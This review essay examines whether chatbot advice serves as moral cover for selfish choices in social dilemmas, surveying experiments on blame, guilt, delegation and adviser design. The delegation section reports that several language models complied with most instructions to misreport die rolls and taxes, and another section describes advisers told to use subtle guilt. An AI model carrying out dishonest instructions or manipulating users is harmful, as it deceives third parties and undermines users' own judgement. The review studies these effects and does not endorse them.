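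The other study avoided this problem by having people rate how much each party was at fault, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read about an AI described as a tall 30-year-old with a dog and a love of hiking blamed the AI more (3.03 compared with 2.36) but did not blame the company any less. A chatbot with a name and personality may therefore attract more blame without reducing the blame on the person who followed its advice, though this is partly a guess because Joo's scenarios didn't include such a person.

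### Whether people feel less guilty

In *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how guilty people expected to feel about keeping money after a billing error. In one study, 303 people imagined that a shop had charged them $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. The table shows their average answers on seven-point scales.

| Who or what handled the checkout | Expected guilt if they said nothing | Intention to report the error |
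|---|---|---|
| Human cashier | 5.52 | 5.60 |
| AI | 5.10 | 5.03 |
| Self-checkout machine | 4.83 | 4.48 |

People expected to feel less guilty with an AI than with a cashier, and an earlier study about a restaurant bill had a similar result. In a third study, people who saw AI as more humanlike expected to feel guiltier and were more willing to report the error.

These results come from transactions handled by an AI, so they don't show that AI advice reduces guilt. Someone who defects on a chatbot's advice is still taking advantage of other people. Making an AI seem more human could even have opposite effects in the two cases. Customers may feel guiltier about exploiting a humanlike checkout, while a humanlike adviser may seem better able to share the blame.

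Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, come closer to testing how people judge themselves after advice. In their second study, 587 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Riley had to divide $10 with a stranger. An AI adviser called Delphi, trained to reflect what most people consider right and wrong, described keeping $8 as either ethical or unethical. The table shows how participants judged the decision to keep $8, on a scale from −50 (very bad and blameworthy) to 50 (very good and praiseworthy).

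| Delphi's verdict on keeping $8 | When they had kept the $8 | When Riley had |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants judged themselves less harshly than Riley only when Delphi had approved. This is consistent with self-serving use of advice, though even then they thought they deserved some blame. The study had no version without Delphi, so it can't show whether approval reduced their self-blame or disapproval increased it. Participants also only imagined keeping the money, and someone who had really taken $6 more than a stranger would have a stronger motive to find an excuse.

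The judgements of Riley are harder to explain. Participants were harsher when Delphi had approved of Riley's choice, but the evaluators in the punishment experiment were more lenient towards people who had followed selfish advice. The punishment experiment is better evidence about how people judge others, because the evaluators paid to punish real choices. A third study by Dong and Bocian also found no sign that approval made judgements of others harsher. Compared with a version without AI, Delphi's approval improved judgements of a person of the participant's own gender by 9.4 points and of someone of another gender by 1 point. These estimates are uncertain, with about 70 people in each group, but they suggest that people may accept the excuse more readily from someone they identify with.

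Other evidence suggests that people feel no less guilty or responsible when they involve an AI in a decision than when they involve another person. Feier and colleagues describe a dictator-game experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, in which people felt about as guilty and responsible when they shared the decision with a machine as when they shared it with a person. In the study of advice about die rolls, participants likewise felt that they shared responsibility as much with AI advisers as with human ones.

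### Handing the dishonest act to a machine

People can also have an AI system act for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with the die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways. The table shows roughly how many were honest.

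| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | State what to report for each of the six possible rolls | 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

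The 95% is much higher than the 39% in the original Zurich experiment. Here the rolls appeared on a computer screen, so participants had less privacy than in Zurich, and cheating as much as possible earned only 25 cents more than reporting honestly.

The differences between the interfaces are large, but the goal-setting interface makes dishonesty look somewhat more common than it was, because participants counted as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Someone who chose the next of its seven settings counted as having partly cheated. Köbis and colleagues also compared the reported numbers directly and reached the same conclusions.

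The researchers argue that people cheat more when they can get a machine to lie without telling it exactly how. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, they compare this to asking someone to minimise your tax bill and looking the other way, instead of explaining how to lie on the form. This kind of moral wiggle room can't explain all the cheating, because a quarter of the participants who wrote rules for the machine were dishonest, even though they had to specify every lie. Perhaps writing a rule for die rolls that haven't happened yet feels less like lying.

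Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the experiments don't show that delegating reduced guilt. Their explanation is therefore based on what people did, which would also fit the simpler explanation that some people turned the dial without thinking of it as cheating.

Being able to give vague instructions may matter more than giving them to a machine. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a language model and a human agent. About a quarter requested dishonest reports, similar to the share when people set explicit rules, and they did not clearly ask the model to cheat more than the human. In a task about declaring taxable income, people intended to declare 82.9% of it through a model and 85.0% through a person.

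The models followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by following instructions. The four models, released in 2023 and 2024, complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-rolling task and 60% in the tax task.

Köbis and colleagues also tested three messages intended to stop the models from cheating: a statement that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and an explicit ban on ever misreporting one. They put each message either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the die-rolling task, GPT-4 usually stopped cheating after any of the messages, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually kept cheating unless the explicit ban came at the end of the request. A user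 who wants to cheat won't add that ban, so the service's operator would have to add it automatically and reword it for each kind of task.

### Why delegating isn't the same as asking for advice

Someone who delegates by turning the dial towards profit never types a false number, and may not know which rolls the machine will misreport. Someone who takes advice still has to carry it out, knowing how it affects the others, so they have less room to claim ignorance.

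The high rates of dishonesty with the dial are therefore a poor guide to the effect of advice. The condition with explicit rules is a little closer to advice, because participants had to state each lie, but the machine still made the reports.

A machine that refuses to misreport a die roll prevents the lie unless the person takes over, but a user can still defect after a chatbot refuses to recommend it. The refusal does take away an excuse, and if the user ignores the chatbot's advice to contribute, the punishment experiment suggests that others will punish the user more harshly than if there had been no advice.

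The distinction can disappear in practice. A user might ask a chatbot how to pay as little as possible towards a shared holiday, then let it negotiate with the group. The request sets a goal for the chatbot, much as the dial does, and the user could approve its messages without reading them closely. They could then tell their friends both that the chatbot recommended the split and that they didn't know exactly what it wrote.

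### Choosing a helper who will be selfish

People who want an excuse should prefer helpers who are likely to provide one. Some evidence from delegation supports this. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose agents to make donations for them. They tended to pick the agents who gave the least, and donations fell. Köbis and colleagues let people choose agents after seeing how the agents had reported earlier die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

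Such choices may just reflect a wish for more money. A person who intends to cheat should choose an agent who cheats, even if this does not ease their conscience. Studies in which the agent offers no financial advantage are more informative. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had people divide $10 with a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% used ChatGPT anyway, and they gave less than the others. Prosocial people were more likely to use it than selfish people.

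This fits the idea that people who care about fairness need an excuse more. But people chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have planned to give less from the start. Suppose people give $3 on average when ChatGPT isn't available. If the 35% who involve it give $2 and the other 65% give $3.54, the overall average is still about $3, and less generous people would simply have been more likely to involve ChatGPT. To show that it made people less generous, researchers would need to compare everyone who had the option with a randomly chosen group who didn't.

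Other results suggest that people don't always look for an excuse, though they may use one that is readily available. In the second study by Köbis and colleagues, which had 801 participants, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. The researchers expected more of them to delegate when the interface allowed vague instructions, but about half delegated with every interface. Feier and colleagues found no significant difference between the share of people who relied on a machine and the share who relied on a person.

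Getting the advice one wants from a chatbot can take very little effort. Dong and Bocian obtained both of Delphi's verdicts on the same $8 split by slightly changing the question, such as by capitalising its first word. Current chatbots are probably more consistent, but a user can still ask several of them and mention only the answer they like. None of these studies measured how often people do this.

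### What a direct test of moral cover would need

A direct test would start with people who have already decided to defect. Participants could play one round of the four-player public goods game for real money and lock in their choices. The researchers would then randomly assign each defector to read a chatbot's case for keeping the points, its case for contributing, or an unrelated text. Since the choice is final, the advice can't affect it. If defectors feel less guilty after reading the case for keeping the points, the advice has eased their conscience.

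The researchers could also measure guilt by letting defectors send some of their points to the other players afterwards. If defectors send an average of 20 points after the unrelated text and 12 after the selfish advice, the advice has reduced how much they are willing to give up to make amends.

Other participants should be able to choose what to read, or to read nothing. Once their decisions are final, defectors have no practical use for advice, so choosing to read an argument for keeping the points would suggest that they want reassurance. But people may simply enjoy reading arguments they agree with, which the researchers could check by giving contributors the same options. If defectors will give up five points to read an argument supporting their decision and contributors will give up only one, this enjoyment is unlikely to fully explain the defectors' choice.

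To test whether people cite the advice, the researchers could let each player send a short explanation to onlookers who can pay to punish them. They would record how often defectors mention advice to keep the points and how often they leave out advice to contribute. Some players might claim advice they never received, which is easy to do in everyday life. The researchers could then test whether mentioning the chatbot reduces punishment by showing onlookers the same explanation with or without the mention.

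A player who cites the advice may sincerely believe that it describes what other people consider acceptable. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses the Krupka–Weber task, which could help measure this. In the task, people rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. Players who had read the selfish advice could rate defecting. If the advice did not change their ratings but they still cited it, they would probably be using it as an excuse.

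None of this shows whether the prospect of an excuse makes people defect in the first place. For that, the researchers would have to give players the advice before they choose and randomly tell them whether onlookers will see it. These results are invented:

| Advice before choosing | Whether onlookers will see the advice | Players who defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% |
| Case for keeping the points | No | 42% |
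| Case for keeping the points | Yes | 50% |

Here, advice that nobody else will see still raises defection by 7 percentage points, because it persuades players or excuses them in their own eyes. The further 8 points come from players who expect the advice to excuse them in front of others. Players in the second group, whose advice is hidden from others, must not be able to mention it, or they would have the same excuse. An experiment would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points, far more than most of the studies described here had.

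## What reduces overreliance and the use of advice as an excuse

The remedy depends on why people follow selfish advice. If they trust AI systems too much, they need help judging what the systems recommend. If they want an excuse, this help is unlikely to change their behaviour much, but holding them accountable for their choice might. Developers can also change the advice.

Most of the research so far is about improving people's judgement, and nearly all of it uses questions with correct answers.

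### Helping people judge the advice

One popular idea is to have people answer a question themselves before seeing the AI system's recommendation. Someone who has already thought about the problem should be more likely to notice a mistake. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before accepting an answer.

However, in an experiment by Spillner and colleagues in which people judged students' chances of graduating, deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation increased overreliance. The odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 1.6 times as high for the 146 people who decided first as for the 152 who saw the recommendation straight away. For example, if 50% of those who saw a wrong recommendation straight away accepted it, about 61% of those who decided first would.

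People seemed more open to the recommendation after working on the problem, perhaps because they had discovered how hard it was. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because participants who weren't interested could have kept their first answer and ignored the system, which would have made deciding first look helpful. But the participants had nothing at stake, and they didn't learn during the task whether they were right.

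According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing people to think has reduced automatic acceptance of AI advice in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such measures failed, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

A more targeted approach is to intervene only when someone trusts the system too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), participants made 30 decisions in a row with a simulated AI system. Each time, they answered alone, saw its recommendation, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors in the study accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low,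 compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the system adapt to these ratings. When trust was above 8, the system added one or two reasons why its recommendation might be wrong. This reduced overreliance at high trust by 10% to 23%, among doctors and among laypeople answering science questions. When trust was below 5, the system gave reasons supporting its recommendation, and people rejected good advice less often. Giving counterarguments every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Making highly trusting people wait 10 seconds before their final answer also reduced overreliance in the science task.

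These results are promising, but each condition had only 20 to 30 people, and the system relied on participants reporting their trust after every question. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust from behaviour instead, the predictions were especially poor at identifying very high or low trust. Ordinary chatbot users also seldom see a correct answer they could use to adjust their trust, especially on questions such as what they owe their flatmates.

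Social dilemmas raise a further problem, because selfish advice may contain no mistake. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. In the four-player game, a player can easily check that keeping 100 points leaves them 50 points better off. But checking will confirm that the chatbot was right, and may make the player more willing to defect.

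Questioning the advice's assumptions may therefore be more useful than checking its arithmetic. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of doing this with 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. The one that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding to mental effort, although participants thought a "what if" version helped them more. A chatbot that recommends defecting could ask users whether they really expect never to deal with the other people involved again.

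Labels that describe an AI adviser's values might also help. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI system when the researchers presented it as having values. Telling users on a label that an adviser counts only the user's own earnings might similarly make them more cautious.

A label can also help people choose between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could pass decisions to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Accuracy scores helped people avoid the poor systems but didn't change how often they used AI. For social dilemmas, a label could show how often each chatbot recommends defecting. People who want to be fair could use it to avoid selfish advice, but it could also help others find a chatbot that gives them an excuse to defect.

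### Making people answer for their choices

People who want an excuse have little reason to examine it closely. Telling people that an AI wrote the advice didn't reduce lying about die rolls. Paying for correct answers made people slightly more careful with AI advice about films, but in a social dilemma each person earns more by choosing selfishly.

Accountability could make advice less useful as an excuse, but no study described here tests this. The closest evidence suggests that simply making advice visible to others would have mixed effects. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, onlookers punished selfish people more if they had ignored prosocial advice, but less if they had followed selfish advice. Visibility would therefore discourage selfishness when a chatbot recommended sharing, but would protect selfish people from some punishment when it recommended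 selfishness.

Punishment was also too mild to make selfishness unprofitable, whatever the advice, so accountability would need harsher consequences, such as losing friends or a good reputation.

The paper suggests that people see a selfish act as more autonomous when it goes against advice. If so, onlookers may be less forgiving when they can see how much the user did to get the advice. A flatmate who shows only the chatbot's answer appears to have followed a recommendation, but the choice looks much more like the flatmate's own if the others can also see that the question was "How can I get out of cleaning?" Researchers could test this by showing onlookers the same advice with different questions.

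People might keep quiet about advice that makes them look bad. Erlei and colleagues describe a similar problem in markets. Sellers often succeed in hiding unfavourable information, even though in theory those with good products reveal their quality and buyers assume the worst of those who say nothing. Likewise, a defector's silence about advice can make onlookers suspicious only if they know that the defector asked for some. Requiring people to share all their conversations would solve this, but it would seriously invade their privacy and be hard to justify for something as minor as a cleaning rota.

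### Changing the adviser

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI adviser argues for cooperation instead of selfishness. The 1,283 participants played five rounds, usually in groups of five. In each round, each player received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute towards preventing a fictional flood. If a group of five raised at least 30 tokens, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that they all lost everything from that round.

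Players with an AI adviser first named a contribution, chatted with the adviser for at least 30 seconds, and then made their final choice. Some advisers adapted their arguments to whether a questionnaire had classed the player as cooperative or individualistic. Everyone in a group had the same type of adviser.

| What players received | Average contribution, out of 10 | Rounds in which the group reached the target, out of 5 | Average bonus |
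|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed messages in favour of contributing more | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| AI arguing for higher contributions | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| The same, adapted to the player | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| AI arguing for lower contributions | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| The same, adapted to the player | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The cooperative advisers helped mostly at the start of the game, while the selfish advisers had a larger effect that lasted throughout. The selfish advisers' own users earned bonuses 21% to 28% lower than those of players without advice, because everyone in the group heard arguments for contributing less. One player reasoned that giving 7 tokens would be enough, because the group had raised 31 when that player gave 8. If all five players had given one token less, the total would have been 26, and the group would have missed the target.

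Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. However, the selfish advisers also asked for bigger changes, typically suggesting that players contribute 2 to 3 tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested about 1 more. Compared with players who received no advice, contributions changed by roughly 0.3 tokens for each token of suggested change, in both directions. The cooperative advisers also had less room to help, because the average contribution without advice was already above the 6 tokens per player that the group needed. Selfish behaviour may still be easier to entrench, but this experiment probably exaggerates the difference.

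The results are further evidence against the view that people have mostly made up their minds before they get advice. Players first named a contribution, and those with a selfish adviser then lowered it. Among players classed as cooperative, only the selfish advisers clearly changed contributions. This is some of the best evidence that selfish advice can affect people who weren't already looking for an excuse.

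The fixed messages made almost no difference, so a standard reminder to think of the group may do little. Møller and colleagues also note that earlier AI assistants, which supplied missing information or encouraged strategic thinking, had little or no effect on cooperation. Their own advisers did better, possibly because they used persuasion.

Developers could also change what a model tries to achieve, although most of the evidence comes from models playing games rather than advising people. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous and exploitative programs. They added one sentence reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not earn the most over the whole game. Without the reminder, Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the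 exploitative ones. The reminder widened this gap to 80 points. It didn't help a model without reasoning, which still cooperated slightly more with the exploitative programs.

How the relationship between the players is described can also affect how much a model cooperates. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) describes an experiment by Lorè and colleagues in which GPT-4 cooperated as much as possible in a prisoner's dilemma between friends, but as little as possible when the setting was business or work. A chatbot could therefore ask who the other people are before it recommends anything.

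Training a model to pursue the group's interest can improve results in one social dilemma and worsen them in another. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) optimised a small Qwen model for a social objective with two different methods. In a public goods game with a target, the success rate rose from 0% to 99% with one method and to 100% with the other, though models trained with the latter hit the target exactly in only 18% of cases. In a trust game, both methods lowered total welfare, from 93.5% of the maximum to 60.1%.

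Making chatbots less sycophantic seems safer, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to repair a conflict after talking to a less affirming chatbot. But a chatbot that challenged everyone equally would also argue with generous users, so the average contribution might not change. To raise it, the chatbot would have to challenge selfish plans more than generous ones, which means taking a position on what people should do.

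### What an incomplete answer leaves out

Even without pressing anyone to cooperate, a chatbot can give a more complete answer. Suppose a player in the four-person game asks whether to contribute, and the chatbot gives this invented reply:

> Keep your 100 points. Anything you contribute doubles, but the group splits it four ways, so you get back only half of what you put in. Whatever the others do, you end up with 50 more points by keeping all of yours than by contributing them all.

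The reply doesn't mention that its recommendation assumes a single round and a player who cares only about their own points. It also leaves out what each choice does to the other three. A fuller version might be:

> If you contribute, you give up 50 points and each of the other three players gains 50. Everyone ends up with 200 points if all four of you contribute and 100 if nobody does. If you will play only once and care only about your own points, it makes sense to keep them. If each point for another player matters to you at least a third as much as one of your own, it makes sense to contribute. Contributing can also earn you more if you may play again. For example, if the others contribute now but would stop for good after you kept your points, you do at least as well by contributing when the chance of another round is at least one in three. If they won't contribute whatever you do, you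 can't earn back what you give. Do you expect to play with them again, and how much do their results matter to you?

Contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 50 points and gives each of the three others 50 points, whatever the others do. If the player values each point for another person at a fraction *w* of their own, contributing is worthwhile when 150*w* ≥ 50, so *w* must be at least 1/3. Contributing in a single round therefore doesn't require a player to care about others as much as themselves.

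The longer answer includes the same argument for defecting, but it begins with the effect on the other players and explains when the argument applies. A user who wants an excuse could still quote only the sentence about keeping the points, but anyone who saw the full reply would notice what was missing.

A more complete answer also has drawbacks. Some people seem to prefer clear instructions, and the longer answer doesn't give any until the user answers its questions. In everyday life, the chatbot won't have information about the payoffs or the chance of meeting again, so a precise threshold could make guesses look like facts. When someone asks about a cleaning rota, the chatbot could just point out who will do the work if they don't, and that their flatmates may stop cleaning as well.

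An experiment could give some players the short answer, some the full answer, and others the full answer followed by a recommendation to contribute. If the full answer alone made no difference, missing information would not be the main problem. The players would either have known the consequences already or not cared enough about them.

### How far an adviser should press for cooperation

One reason to press users to cooperate is that the people defecting would harm, such as the flatmates, aren't part of the conversation and can't object to the chatbot's advice. Norms of cooperation also usually benefit the user. In the flood game, everyone with a selfish adviser could have earned more if the whole group had ignored the advice. A chatbot with millions of users may be advising several members of the same group, and advice that seems reasonable for one of them can leave them all worse off if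 they all follow it.

The main objection is that the choice belongs to the user, who normally knows the situation much better than the chatbot does. A person who asks whether to skip a turn at cleaning may have done the last five, be ill, or live with people who never do their share. A chatbot that pushes them to be generous could be helping others exploit them.

Li and Shirado warn that free riders easily exploit unconditional generosity. They want models that neither always recommend giving nor default to short-sighted self-interest. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly tries to train models that cooperate but stop when there is evidence that the other side isn't cooperating. An adviser could likewise recommend that a user contribute first and reconsider if nobody else does.

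Cooperation can also harm people outside the group. Suppose two shops each earn £100 a day when both charge low prices and £150 when both charge high ones. If only one charges low prices, it earns £200 and the other earns £50. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the shops, in which cooperating means keeping prices high. Together they earn £100 a day more than if both charged low prices, but their customers might lose £140. An adviser that recognised the dilemma and automatically recommended cooperation would be recommending collusion. Li and Shirado similarly note that punishment can help sustain harmful norms as well as useful ones.

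These objections count against pressing everyone to cooperate, but much less against telling users how their choice affects others. That information would help users decide, and in the case of the shops it would include the effect on customers. Leaving it out also influences the decision, because a user who sees only their own payoff is more likely to choose on that basis.

Persuasion is harder to defend, even for a good cause. Møller and colleagues instructed their cooperative advisers to influence players subtly. For players classed as cooperative, the instructions included "subtle guilt" about letting the team down. With individualistic players, the advisers were to present contributing as insurance against losing everything, which is at least relevant to the decision. Personalisation makes the difference between informing and manipulating more important. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that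 a system that tracks a user's trust could help someone mislead that user.

### What developers' guidelines say

OpenAI's guidelines address both sides of this dispute in general terms. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it balances users' autonomy with precautions against helping them to cause harm or abuse. These precautions protect third parties in serious cases, but advice to skip a turn at cleaning would probably not count as harm.

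The February 2025 version told the assistant not to agree to everything like a sycophant, and said it could politely push back if a request conflicted with established principles or the user's best interests. The user's interests are a good reason to challenge someone who is about to lose their flatmates' cooperation over one evening's cleaning, but a weaker reason to challenge a driver who cuts in front of strangers they will never see again. An objection to the driver would have to rest on a principle about how to treat other people.

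OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also distinguishes its highest-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. It describes the defaults as helpful in many cases but unsuitable for some users or contexts. If mentioning the effect on other people were only a default, a user who wanted selfish advice could ask the chatbot to leave it out. Allowing this can be legitimate, for example when a tenant uses an assistant to negotiate the rent. The tenant doesn't need it to argue the landlord's case, and the landlord can use an assistant too. But flatmates who don't know that one of them has consulted a chatbot have no such opportunity to respond.
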